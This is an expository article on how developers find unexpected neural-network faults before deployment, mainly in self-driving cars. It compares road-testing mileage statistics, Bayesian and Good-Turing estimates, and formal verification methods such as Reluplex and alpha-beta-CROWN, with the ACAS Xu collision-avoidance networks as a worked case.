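# Real-world testing and systematic analysis as ways to find unexpected neural network behaviour before deployment

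## What counts as unexpected behaviour, and the ways of looking for it

Neural networks learn their behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Carmakers use them to detect pedestrians and cyclists in camera images, and medical device makers use them to read scans. Like other software, they sometimes behave wrongly. Some of this behaviour is unexpected in the strict sense that the developers had written no test or requirement that covered it.

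Developers can look for unexpected behaviour through road testing, which means driving the system in real traffic, with or without a safety driver, and recording what goes wrong. They can also use systematic analysis, which means deliberately searching for faults with mathematical proofs, generated tests, simulated traffic or an examination of the numbers inside the network. Both methods take time and money, and neither finds every fault.

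### How a trained network turns input into output

A camera image reaches the network as a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. In a simple network, every unit in the first layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, a common choice is

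a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

so that a negative sum becomes zero. The result, a, is the unit's activation. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer yields the output, which might be a score for "cyclist" and the position of a box around the rider. Nobody sets the weights by hand. A training program runs labelled images through the network, measures how far each output lies from its label, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that narrows the gap. It gets that direction from the gradient, which gives the change in the error for a small change in each weight.

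Ordinary braking software might contain a line that orders full braking when an obstacle is closer than 20 metres. A reviewer can read that line and ask what happens when the obstacle is 21 metres away. A neural network's code contains only the multiplication and addition, and would look much the same if the network graded tumours. The network distinguishes a cyclist from a lamp post using its weights, often many millions of them, and a single weight rarely has a meaning that a reviewer could check. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes the weighting as commonly inscrutable and adds that the training data take the place of the requirements. A reviewer who wants to know whether the developers thought about cyclists on bridges therefore has to search a collection of images that may not include one. Finding a similar image gives little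 reassurance, because the network can produce different outputs for two scenes that look almost alike to a person.

### Fault, trigger, failure and oracle

Suppose a self-driving car is crossing a bridge while a cyclist approaches and traffic flows on the road below. The training data contained no such scene, and the network's weights happen to produce a low cyclist score whenever vehicles are moving underneath. The car brakes too late. The fault is this property of the weights, which has been present since the end of training and remains present on every road, including those without bridges. The trigger is the combination of the cyclist and the traffic below. The failure is this single instance of late braking. The oracle is the means of determining that the car braked too late, such as a minimum distance written into a simulator or the safety driver's judgement.

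These terms follow, with small changes, the standard vocabulary for computer systems in general that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They call a fault dormant until it has an effect. They also place an error between fault and failure, meaning a wrong state inside the system that may or may not reach the outside. If the cyclist on the bridge turns round and rides away, the low score was an error and no failure followed. Someone could have caught that error by reading the scores, but not by watching the road.

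Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) argue in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that "fault" is not a sound idea, because programmers identify a fault only by the change that repairs it, and endless different changes would repair the same failures. Two teams debugging the same program could therefore list different faults. Frankl and colleagues prefer the term "failure region", meaning a set of inputs on which the program fails, where some repair would remove exactly those failures. The objection is stronger for neural networks, because they have no faulty line of code to point to and the usual repair, retraining, changes many weights at once. "Fault" is still a useful word for a lasting property of a system, but any count of faults depends on someone's decision about where one ends and the next begins.

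Testers will detect the fault on the bridge only if the trigger occurs and a person or rule flags the output as wrong. The chance of detection is therefore the chance that the trigger occurs multiplied by the chance that the resulting failure is recognised. If a fleet meets a trigger ten times a year and observers recognise one such failure in five, they will report it about twice a year. If a safety driver brakes early out of habit and records nothing, the fault remains undiscovered even though the trigger occurred.

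Recognising unexpected behaviour is often harder than triggering it. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, divides a test into input, program, output and oracle, and treats only the oracle as difficult. The oracle is the means of judging whether the output is correct. The review's example is a function that reports whether 1900 was a leap year. The correct answer is "no", but the tester needs a way of knowing that. Simulation supplies some of this knowledge because the simulator records the true position of every object. *MoDitector* (2025) describes a testing method for driving systems that uses these records to check the perception and prediction modules separately, as well as checking whether the car crashed. For planning and control, where many actions are acceptable, the researchers took immediate braking as the correct action when they re-ran the failures. This is convenient,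 but immediate braking is not always safe, for example when a lorry is close behind.

Language models that carry out tasks with software tools show the difficulty more clearly. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the same request can produce several acceptable answers, so a tester cannot compare the output with one stored reply. The oracle that judges the output can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) observes that every test run uses the oracle without testing it. Its faults therefore go unnoticed unless someone plants errors to check whether it detects them.

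### Expected and unexpected bugs

"Unexpected" behaviour here means problems that nobody yet suspects, as distinct from suspected problems whose risk needs measuring. Yoav Hollander, the founder of Foretellix, which makes verification tools for autonomous vehicles, drew this distinction in *What's new in AV verification* (2017), his report from a trade symposium in Stuttgart. At the symposium, Hardi Hungar of the German Aerospace Center explained how to simulate a vehicle cutting in ahead of a self-driving car many times, with distances and speeds drawn from their expected frequencies in traffic. Hollander asked why anyone hunting for bugs would use ordinary frequencies when bugs lie in the corner cases. Hungar replied that he was describing the needs of regulators, who want to estimate the probability and severity of problems they already suspect. They assume that manufacturers will deal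 with the rest.

Hollander gives two examples of a car that stops too late for a cyclist. In the first, the camera or brakes were too weak, or the car merged its sensor data too slowly. This bug is expected because engineers knew that each of these problems could happen, and the combined performance fell short under some conditions. In the second, the car fails only when the cyclist appears within seconds of the switch from manual to automatic driving, or only on a bridge with traffic below it, and the bug is unexpected. A reader objected that every unexpected bug becomes expected once somebody finds it. Hollander answered that he meant categories of suspected trouble, not particular known bugs, and conceded that the distinction has grey areas.

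Engineering methods differ in how much they require engineers to know in advance. Fault tree analysis, in which engineers draw the combinations of component failures that could lead to an accident, requires a complete list of problems and their probabilities. Random simulation with realistic frequencies requires the list but not the probabilities. Coverage-driven verification, which Hollander favours, requires no complete list. It mixes many conditions at random and tracks which combinations the tests have reached. Hollander has a commercial interest in favouring it, and the post offers examples but no measurements. Even without measurements, it follows logically that an estimate based on a list of known problems leaves out any problem missing from the list.

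Some unexpected bugs lie in the requirements. Hollander (2025), in *Spec bugs*, describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had thought that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe, so no checker would have flagged it. He writes that such bugs are obvious once found, but that developers cannot list them beforehand. The problem is larger for networks that map sensor data directly to driving. According to Hollander, their developers often start with almost no specification beyond imitating good human drivers, but more safely, and add scenarios and checks as they go. Much of what goes wrong early on is then unexpected because the developers have specified so little.

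### Where the inputs come from, and what the tester observes

Ways of looking for unexpected behaviour differ in where the inputs come from and in what the tester observes, and these two choices are independent. Inputs can come from ordinary exposure to the world or be constructed deliberately. Frankl and colleagues call the first approach operational testing, in which the tester waits for failures to surface, and the second debug testing, in which the tester tries to provoke them. In either case, the tester may observe only the network's outputs or its internals as well. People often merge the two choices into one, between testing on the road and examining the network's internals.

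| Source of inputs | Outputs only | Internals too |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exposure | Road testing judged by what the car does: collisions, late braking, interventions by the safety driver | Road testing with a log of intermediate signals or activations |
| Deliberate construction | Simulation judged by collisions and near misses; generated tests that use only outputs | Formal verification; tests generated from activations or gradients; inspection of the internals; simulation with a log of internal signals |

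Simulation appears in both columns because it determines only where the inputs come from. At the Stuttgart symposium, John Redford of Five AI, a British self-driving company, proposed randomising scenarios in simulation and recording not just the car's movements but also whether a person was there, whether the system reported one, and with what certainty. Foretellix described this as a direction of work, not yet a finished tool. Whether such signals count as "internal" depends on where one draws the boundary. A certainty score is internal to the car, but it may be the output of one network inside it. A method is white-box in the narrow sense only if it uses a network's weights, activations or gradients, while a black-box method uses only inputs and outputs.

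Formal verification belongs in the lower right cell, even though it doesn't have to run the network. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and a property, and a program uses the network's weights either to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample. Inspecting the network's internals can belong in different rows, because an analyst may feed the network invented images or recent recordings from the road.

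The lower left cell shows that deliberate search does not require access to a network. Koopman and Wagner describe robustness testing, in which testers send corrupted values, such as damaged laser-scanner data or clock readings that run backwards, into a vehicle's software interfaces. They report that this commonly finds defects that extensive field testing had missed, but they give no counts. The defects they list, such as memory overflows and accepting stale data, are largely in the conventional code around the networks, so finding them reveals little about the learned weights.

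### Three aims

A tester may want to estimate how often a system fails, to find unknown faults, or to show that a given fault is absent. Estimating how often it fails requires inputs that match ordinary use, because testers can't infer the failure rate on the road from failures on specially chosen inputs. For rare crashes, it also requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving, by Koopman and Wagner's calculation. Testers can estimate the rate without explaining the failures. In Robohub's *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* (2017), Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, imagines an explainable system with an incident every 100,000 miles and an unexplainable one with an incident every 150,000. He thinks it would be insane for a law to demand the explainable one.

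Frankl and colleagues construct a case to show that testing can succeed at finding faults but fail to make a system reliable. A program fails on 1.5 per cent of ordinary inputs. One large failure region accounts for 1 per cent, and five small regions account for 0.1 per cent each. The target is a failure rate of 1 per cent or less, which testers can reach by removing either the large region or all five small ones. Two testers get six tests each. The operational tester draws inputs from ordinary use. The debug tester aims one test at each region, with a one in two chance of hitting each small region and a one in a hundred chance of hitting the large one.

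| Result after six tests | Operational testing | Debug testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one failure region | 8.7% | 96.9% |
| Chance of reaching the target | 5.8% | 4.1% |

The debug tester almost always finds something but reaches the target less often, because what it finds is usually small. If it could aim perfectly at the small regions, it would reach the target every time. The paper calls the example somewhat contrived, and its failure rates are far higher than those of a roadworthy car. But it shows that the number of faults found does not measure how reliable the system has become.

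Bertolino and Strigini state in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that testing cannot prove the absence of faults unless it covers every input, and no one can try every possible camera image. A developer who retrains the network after the accident on the bridge can replay that scene and confirm that the car now stops, but Templeton notes that if the system is unexplainable, errors very close to the repaired one may remain. Formal verification can rule out such errors for a set of inputs that somebody has managed to define, but it will not find a kind of wrong behaviour for which nobody stated a property.

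### Four measures

Testing methods can be compared by faults found, time to discovery, cost and false reports. The number of faults found depends on when the counting stops, so the length of a trial can change which method does better. In another example from Frankl and colleagues, debug testing is ahead until about 1,300 tests, when operational testing overtakes it. After 10,000 tests, operational testing leaves on average seven small failure regions, while debug testing leaves all 19.

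Time to discovery is the time from the release that introduced a fault until someone recognises it. It includes the wait for something to trigger the fault and any delay in understanding what happened, but not the time until a repair. The date a robotaxi company recalls its software is therefore usually too late to count as the date of discovery.

The cost of testing includes producing the tests, running them and checking the results, and how it divides among these steps depends on how much of each a developer can automate. Frankl and colleagues give a rule for the simplest case, a program with one rare failure region. If q is the chance that an ordinary input hits the region, d is the chance that a deliberately chosen test does, and the budget covers either T_R ordinary tests or T_D deliberate ones, then deliberate testing is better when d × T_D is greater than q × T_R. If a method makes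 each test ten times as likely to hit the region but twenty times as expensive, the budget is therefore better spent on ordinary tests.

A false report is a reported fault that does not exist or does not matter. Simulation is prone to them, and Templeton expects teams to fix each error they find there unless they judge that it is not a real error or is too rare to be worth fixing. Road testing also produces false reports, for example when a safety driver takes over from a car that was about to brake. The oracle affects both the number of false reports and the number of faults found. If the simulator flags every approach within two metres instead of one, it will catch more late braking for cyclists, but engineers will also have to examine more cars that were only passing close by.

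## How many miles it takes to meet a rare fault

Developers of self-driving cars usually report road testing in miles. Testers can use the mileage to support a claim about how often the car fails, and to calculate their chance of encountering a particular fault. Both calculations start from the probability that a car drives that far without a failure.

### Driving without a failure

Suppose a car fails at random, at an average rate of r failures per mile. It gets through one mile with probability 1 − r and through n miles with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very close to exp(−rn). A tester who wants to claim with confidence C that the rate is below r needs a clean run so long that a car with rate r would complete it with a probability of only 1 − C. Solving exp(−rn) = 1 − C gives

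n = −ln(1 − C) / r.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to deaths on American roads. There were 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, and dividing by 1.09 per 100 million gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Paddock said in RAND's announcement, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

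Confidence of 95 per cent means that a car no safer than the benchmark would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, not that the car has a 95 per cent probability of being safe. Even a car twice as safe as the average human driver would complete 275 million miles without a death only 22 per cent of the time, and a car ten times as safe would do so 74 per cent of the time. If one death occurs, the same confidence requires about 435 million miles in all. At 50 per cent confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, 64 million miles without a death are enough.

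### Estimating a rate and beating human drivers

Cars will have failures during testing, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it takes to measure a failure rate. If testers count x deaths, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. To reduce the margin to 20 per cent of the count, testers need (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' fatality rate.

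A regulator may instead want evidence that the car is safer than human drivers. If h is the human death rate and a is the car's true, lower rate, the required mileage is

n = a × ((z₁ + z₂) / (h − a))².

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence, and z₂ depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real improvement in safety. With z₂ = 0 the power is 50 per cent, so the test would miss a real improvement half the time. For a car that is 20 per cent safer, the formula then gives 5 billion miles. Raising the power to 80 per cent makes z₂ 0.842 and increases the distance to 11 billion miles.

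These two results explain why people quote different figures from the same study. The summary tables in the RAND report and in the journal edition give 11 billion miles, while *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND for 5 billion. Both figures appear in both editions. The table below uses the higher statistical power and assumes the same hundred cars.

| What the test must show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
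|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate lower than the human one, for a car that is truly 20% safer | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

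Smaller improvements take longer tests to demonstrate. For a car only 5 per cent safer, the required distance rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion, which would take nearly 10,000 years to drive.

How long the testing takes depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week covers almost five times the yearly distance of RAND's hundred cars. It would complete 65 million miles in about eight months and 275 million in 2.6 years, but 11 billion would still take more than a century. Road testing is therefore a practical way to compare crash rates statistically, but not to detect modest improvements in the death rate.

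Kalra and Paddock consider even their larger figures optimistic, because they treat the rate for human drivers as fixed and exactly known. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and one study they cite suggests that 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes go unreported. The journal edition, *Driving to safety* (2016), adds that developers will change the cars during a test lasting years. It also discloses that Kalra's spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, though readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

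The formula is unreliable for large improvements in safety because it uses a normal approximation, which Kalra and Paddock themselves say suits cases with more than about 30 expected failures. At 80 per cent power, any car more than about 31 per cent safer than human drivers falls outside that range. For a car 80 per cent safer, the formula gives 177 million miles and an expected 0.4 deaths. That mileage is too low, because even a test with no deaths needs 275 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* makes the same general criticism of the RAND, Mobileye and Volvo calculations, and proposes a separate method for tests with no more than ten fatal crashes.

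### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers had met this problem long before self-driving cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined software whose acceptable chance of failure was about one in a billion per ten-hour flight. A program that just met this limit would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000.

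Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then considered whether testers could extrapolate from the faults they had already repaired. In an earlier experiment, researchers had removed six bugs from a program one by one and measured its failure probability after each repair. The probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures and calculated that the program would reach the aircraft standard once testers had removed 23 bugs. Testers would have to wait 340,000 years for the last of the 23 to cause a failure.

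Redundancy did not solve this problem either. Three versions of a program, written by separate teams and combined by majority vote, can be far more reliable than any single version if they fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than independence would predict. To prove independence for a highly reliable system, testers would have to observe joint failures, which are as rare as the failures they set out to measure.

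Butler and Finelli reserve the term "ultrareliable" for failure rates below one in 10 million per hour. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is about 2.7 in 10 million per hour, so a system that only matched human drivers would fall just short of ultrareliable. Some developers have set themselves a target a hundred times safer, which is well within the ultrareliable range.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also writing in 1993, derived the limit with Bayesian reasoning, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates and revises them as evidence arrives. An assessor who starts with every rate equally plausible and then sees n miles without a failure should put the probability of another m failure-free miles at n/(n + m). After 275 million failure-free miles, the chance of another 275 million is therefore one half. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that failure-free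 testing alone could not support such claims within a feasible time, and that assessors would have to combine it with other evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar tension in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

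### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Before a car goes on the road, its developers have simulated it, tested its parts and perhaps proved something about its emergency systems. Bayesian methods can take this evidence into account, but they usually require a complete probability distribution over all possible failure rates. When testing produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, and an assessor who chooses a shape for convenience adds assumptions that no evidence supports.

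*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) offers a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the probability θ that the car already meets a strict engineering target ε, and a lower limit on any car's failure rate, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. Infinitely many probability distributions over the failure rate fit these two statements. The researchers prove which one gives the lowest confidence in the car, and use it. It puts all the probability on two failure rates, one that meets the target and one that does not.

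When testing produces no deaths, their theorem leads to a simple formula for the miles needed to claim a rate below p:

n = [ln(C / (1 − C)) − ln(θ / (1 − θ))] / (p − ε).

The next table applies it, at 95 per cent confidence, to the American death rate and to an engineering target a hundred times stricter.

| Confidence before road testing that the car meets the target | Miles needed without a death |
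|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |

The method saves miles for assessors who already have good reason to trust the car. An assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence needs a quarter of the 275 million miles that the classical calculation requires. At 50 per cent there is practically no saving, and a sceptical assessor needs more than 275 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make testing feasible where confidence is already relatively high.

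A single death can eliminate the advantage. If the floor is one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the paper's illustrative value, an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence needs about 1.6 billion miles after one death, compared with 435 million under the classical method. Under the worst-case curve, a car that meets the target is almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it.

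The result then depends on how θ is estimated. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of dangerous faults after long use. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prove a driving network's design correct, and are more hopeful about simple safety subsystems that stop the car and may not need machine learning. The method reduces the driving needed to support a claim about the failure rate, but it does not make the car meet an unknown trigger any sooner.

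### Finding one particular fault

If a fault alone causes an average of r failures per mile, the chance of discovering it by seeing at least one of those failures in n miles is 1 − exp(−rn).

If a car meets a certain trigger once in 2 million miles, and the trigger causes a failure half the time, the fault produces one failure per 4 million miles on average. A million miles of testing has a 22 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − exp(−0.25)). For a 95 per cent chance, the testers need 12 million miles. Ten cars that each drive 30,000 miles a year would take 40 years, while a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would take six weeks.

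Both fleets need the same number of miles and will have, on average, about three failures along the way. A large fleet finds the fault sooner because its failures happen sooner. If the cars carry passengers and have no safety driver, the public is exposed to those failures. Developers can avoid this by triggering the fault in accelerated simulation first, provided that the simulator includes the conditions that trigger it.

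The calculation assumes that somebody recognises the first failure. If observers recognise only one failure in five, the required distance rises to 60 million miles. The large fleet then needs 30 weeks and the ten cars need 200 years.

### Many rare triggers

A car has many faults, and what matters after testing is how often the remaining ones will cause failures. Two imaginary cars show how much this can vary. Both fail once in 100,000 miles, but the first has ten faults that each cause a failure once in a million miles, while the second has 10,000 that each do so once in a billion.

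After 3 million miles, each car will have failed about 30 times. The first car's failures come from nine or ten faults, most of which have appeared several times, and repairing them all cuts its failure rate by 95 per cent. In the second car, almost every failure comes from a different fault. Repairing all 30 cuts its failure rate by 0.3 per cent, and halving the rate would take nearly 700 million miles of finding and repairing faults.

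Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on testing and validation, calls such a collection of rare events a heavy tail. Each event is so unlikely that testers may never see it, yet together the events account for much of the risk. A team that repairs what it finds will first remove the common faults and improve quickly, but each later repair will make less difference. The bug-removal experiment that Butler and Finelli used followed this pattern. The first three repairs brought the failure probability down to 0.0026 per input, and each of the next three reduced it by less than half. But that experiment used a conventional program, and researchers would have to measure how heavy the tail is for driving networks.

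Testers can use the faults they have seen to estimate how many failures per mile the unseen faults cause. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who used it for problems such as estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist catches will belong to a new species. That estimate is the number of species caught exactly once, divided by the total number of animals caught. For a car, testers divide the number of faults that have caused exactly one failure by the number of miles driven.

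After 3 million miles in the first imaginary car, testers should expect about 1.5 faults that have each caused exactly one failure. This gives an estimate of one failure from an unseen fault per 2 million miles, which matches the true rate. In the second car, nearly every one of the 30 failures comes from a different fault. The estimate is one per 100,000 miles, the same as the original failure rate, so nearly all of the car's failure risk still comes from faults the testers haven't seen.

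The Good-Turing estimate needs a period without repairs, because a repaired fault cannot appear again. The estimate is also too high if engineers record failures from one fault as several different faults. It gives only the frequency of unseen failures, so a car stopping for no reason counts the same as a car hitting somebody.

### When the assumptions fail

All these figures assume that every mile carries the same, independent chance of failure. Zhao and colleagues accept this as an approximation and give reasons why it may not hold. Triggers such as snow or carnival processions cluster. Suppose the trigger in the worked example occurs in only one of ten cities, where it is ten times as common as the average across all ten. A company that spreads 12 million miles evenly over the ten cities still has a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault. If it drives them all in one city picked at random,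 its chance is about 10 per cent.

The test roads therefore have to match the roads and conditions in which the car will operate. Twelve million miles in a dry city provide almost no evidence about driving on ice. The human benchmark has to match them too. Kalra and Paddock used the death rate for all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, because they were assessing cars that could drive anywhere. For a robotaxi that serves a few cities, they would use a different benchmark.

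Recognition is less reliable than the formulas assume, even for engineers with complete logs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either lets the car carry out its plan or intervenes. The monitor can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. Once it has intervened, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate the alternative, and the result depends on the model they use.

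Many records are also too coarse. In Salako and Muhammad's illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. A less detailed log would show four failures without distinguishing the two kinds. Salako and Muhammad show that even a cautious interpretation of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their analysis assumes that the labels in the log are correct, so mistakes in the reconstructions would add uncertainty.

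### What a new release does to old miles

Developers usually change the software before these tests can be completed. If a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and receives a new release every six weeks, it drives 12 million miles on each version. That is enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault in the worked example, but a fault ten times rarer has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing before the next release. The fleet would go through about 23 releases in 275 million miles.

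Retraining can remove old faults and introduce new ones, and the miles driven before retraining provide no direct evidence about the new ones. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* therefore requires testers to use the same software version that the reliability claim covers.

Restarting the mileage count from zero would be wasteful after a small change to the network, and there are several arguments for still counting some of the earlier miles. One is that if an unchanged emergency system prevents most accidents, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant as the network changes. Zhao and colleagues offer this as a first approximation, but point out that a changed network makes different mistakes, so the emergency system has to handle different failures.

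A developer may also argue that the new release is at least as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this case by asking the assessor for partial beliefs about the failure rates before and after the change, considered jointly. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that the old version met the standard and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse, the guaranteed confidence that the new one meets the standard is 85 per cent. After five such releases with no further evidence, it falls to 45 per cent. More miles and new tests can restore confidence, and better evidence that a release is no worse than the last slows the decline.

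Developers can also point to a trend in reliability. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's cars, collected while the company kept updating its software. In the 2020 paper, the group argues that such extrapolations help with planning but should not be the direct basis for safety decisions. A release can be bad even when the general trend is improving, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls for some road testing of every version.

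Staged deployment limits harm while evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which a company limits its early driving and expands as failure-free operation strengthens the prediction for the next period. A small first stage exposes fewer people to a new fault, but it also takes longer to find one. At 100,000 miles a week, it would take 120 weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault in the worked example.

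## What can be proved about a network without driving it

Unlike road testing, formal verification does not have to wait for a trigger to occur. Given a set X of inputs and a property P that the output should have, a verification program tries to show that

for every input x in X, the output f(x) satisfies P.

The program may prove this, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output violates P) or run out of time.

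### Bounding a small network by hand

Suppose a toy braking network receives two numbers between 0 and 1. The camera supplies x₁ and the radar supplies x₂, and each number measures how strongly that sensor indicates an obstacle. The network has two hidden units and one output, the braking strength y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

An engineer wants to prove that y always lies between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). This is true because y rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1.

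The simplest automatic method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each unit's value, one layer at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. Subtracting 1 gives a range from −1 to 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The bounds on y are then 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. The lower bound combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1, which can't happen, because h₂ reaches 1 only when both inputs are 1, and h₁ is then 2.

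Splitting on the second unit solves the problem. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0 and 1. If the sum is at least 1, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1. In each case the network is linear, so the program can cancel terms that interval arithmetic bounded separately. The first unit needs no split because its sum is never negative.

Linear relaxation, a third method, bounds a unit's output above and below with straight lines. Here z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 ranges from −1 to 1. Over that range, h₂ is never above the line (z + 1)/2 and never below the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line gives y ≥ (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at least 0. The lower line gives y ≤ 2 if α = 0, but y ≤ 1 if α = 1. Choosing α = 1 therefore proves the property here without a split. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the true function add up from layer to layer,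 and the program may still have to split.

### Why the worst case is hard

A network with 300 units that can each be zero or positive has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verification is NP-complete for networks built from such max(0, …) units, known as ReLUs. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a famously hard kind of puzzle, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the solver must find values that make every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes "not c" as 1 − c, and evaluates each clause with a single ReLU:

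clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result is 1 if any of the three terms is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the results for its n clauses. The total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could quickly verify for every network that the total never reaches n could quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

The construction must also exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The paper's formula for this doesn't work because it accepts 0.5. The result still holds, because requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero leaves only 0 and 1.

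Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Any verifier will therefore probably take too long on some networks, although many networks are much easier than the worst case.

### How verifiers avoid most of the cases

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function, and corrects the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, with a unit either active or inactive, only after five corrections to that unit have failed to settle it. In the team's experiments, splitting on about 10 per cent of the units often tightened the bounds enough to determine the state of all the others. In 2019,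 members of the group released a successor, Marabou, which handles more kinds of units and networks.

The most successful current tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, uses branch and bound. It first computes bounds for the whole of X by linear relaxation. If these don't prove the property, it splits a unit or an input range in two and bounds each part. It drops the parts where the bounds prove the property and keeps splitting the rest until no parts remain, it finds a counterexample or time runs out. The "alpha" refers to slopes like the one above, which the tool adjusts using gradients, and the "beta" to a way of including the splits in the bounds. Graphics processors make both steps fast.

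*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) describes an addition that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the search. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the developers' claim that this addition can more than halve the running time on one class of control problems.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

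Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both speeds. Its outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Each network covers a different combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

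The team checked ten properties, of which the table gives seven.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
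| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft behind it: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
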